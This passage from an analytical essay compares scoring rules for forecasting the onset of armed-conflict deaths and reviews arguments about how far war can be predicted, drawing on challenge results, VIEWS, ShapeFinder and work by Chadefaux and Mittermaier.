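
Even a good onset model would gain little on CRPS. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 cell-months with no recent violence nearby turn violent, with 100 deaths each. One forecast gives every cell-month the correct average risk of 0.2%. A much better one correctly gives a 5% risk to a group of 2,000 cell-months that contains half of the outbreaks.

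| Forecast | Total CRPS, in deaths | Gain over "always zero" | Log score for "any deaths?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 20,000 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.2% everywhere | 19,960 | 0.2% | 0.0144 |
| 5% for 2,000 cell-months, 0.1% for the rest | 19,490 | 2.6% | 0.0119 |

The third forecast would be remarkable, since it finds half of all new violence by flagging 2% of quiet places. Its CRPS is 2.6% better than that of a forecast that warns of nothing, while its log score is 18% better than that of a forecast that gives every place the average risk. Tests of whether models can forecast onset should therefore cover quiet places separately, use a score for yes-or-no outcomes, and select the places by what was known at the forecast origin. Published grid-level results rarely do this, but anyone could run the test on the six cell-level entries to the 2023/24 challenge.

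News reports are the most promising source of earlier signals because they change from month to month and can reflect tension before anyone dies. The Conflict Forecast team built its challenge entry on this idea. A leaderboard of average scores cannot show whether its news topics helped in places with no history of violence.

### How predictable is conflict?

Some researchers think that models are close to the limit of what anyone can forecast. Mittermaier and colleagues summarise the reasons for this view, citing Thomas Chadefaux's 2017 article *Conflict forecasting and its limits* among others. Wars depend on decisions by a few people whose behaviour is hard to foresee. Very similar situations lead to war in one place but not in another, and no known combination of causes is sufficient to produce a war. Wars are also rare, so there are few examples to learn from, and the world changes enough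 that old examples become less useful. On this view, conflict may not be systematic enough to predict at all.

Mittermaier and colleagues cite *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (Chadefaux and Schincariol, 2025) for the point that knowing the causes of war does not automatically make predictions reliable. They also cite it for the points that slow-moving risk factors vary too little to help predict timing and that conflict history provides a disproportionate share of the predictive power.

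The challenge results roughly show how predictable deaths have been so far. A forecaster who knows the true risk has a lower CRPS than "always zero", by a fraction equal to that risk. So a calibrated model's percentage gain over "always zero" is roughly the average probability it had given to each death that occurred.

In the fairly quiet years from 2018 to 2020, the tree model assigned the average death a probability of about 10%. That fell to under 2% in 2021 and 2022, the worst years of the war in Ethiopia, and was 4% in 2023, when the war in Gaza began. The model's calibration is untested, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that the largest death tolls in the record are the least predictable.

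Several replies to the pessimists are partly persuasive. Mittermaier and colleagues point out that what looks like chance may be missing information, for example about what armed groups intend. Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which no data could remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data or poor models. The two are hard to tell apart in conflict data because the record is incomplete. Event datasets each contain many events that the others lack, even when they draw on very similar news sources. A model may therefore fail to predict a death partly because of how news of it reached the coders.

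Another reply is that a forecast can be useful without predicting the month in which violence will spike. If a forecast gives a cell a 3% chance of a massacre in any given month, it allows for a sudden spike as an unlikely event. The 3% can be right even if nobody knew the date in advance, and an agency can plan around it. This is the main argument for forecasting distributions, and the results support it. The tree model consistently beat the baselines when scored on distributions, but only sometimes when scored on single numbers. A sceptic can fairly answer that a rule built from past counts also supplies a distribution that is nearly as good.

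Chadefaux and Schincariol do not reject forecasting either. Both have worked on ShapeFinder, which depends on patterns of violence repeating. Models can have some skill even if there is a limit on prediction, and much of the disagreement is about how far below that limit they are.

Evidence on which inputs improve forecasts leans towards the pessimists. The four-input model nearly matches the full VIEWS ensemble, and ShapeFinder beats VIEWS using past deaths alone. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* finds that recent violence and its spread between neighbouring places contribute most to short-range accuracy, while slow-moving structural factors add little. However, almost all the extra inputs researchers have tried are national or slowly changing, and nobody would expect these to reveal the month of an attack.

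A better test of the limit would use a different kind of data, such as local incident reports, which can record many acts of violence that the global datasets miss. The regional models by Mittermaier and colleagues make this practical because data from a body such as the West African bloc ECOWAS could be added to the model for that region alone. If such data raised the probability that the model gives to the average death from one in ten to one in five, and the model stayed calibrated, a lack of information would have been a large part of the problem. If several such attempts did not raise the figure, the case for an inherent limit would be much stronger.
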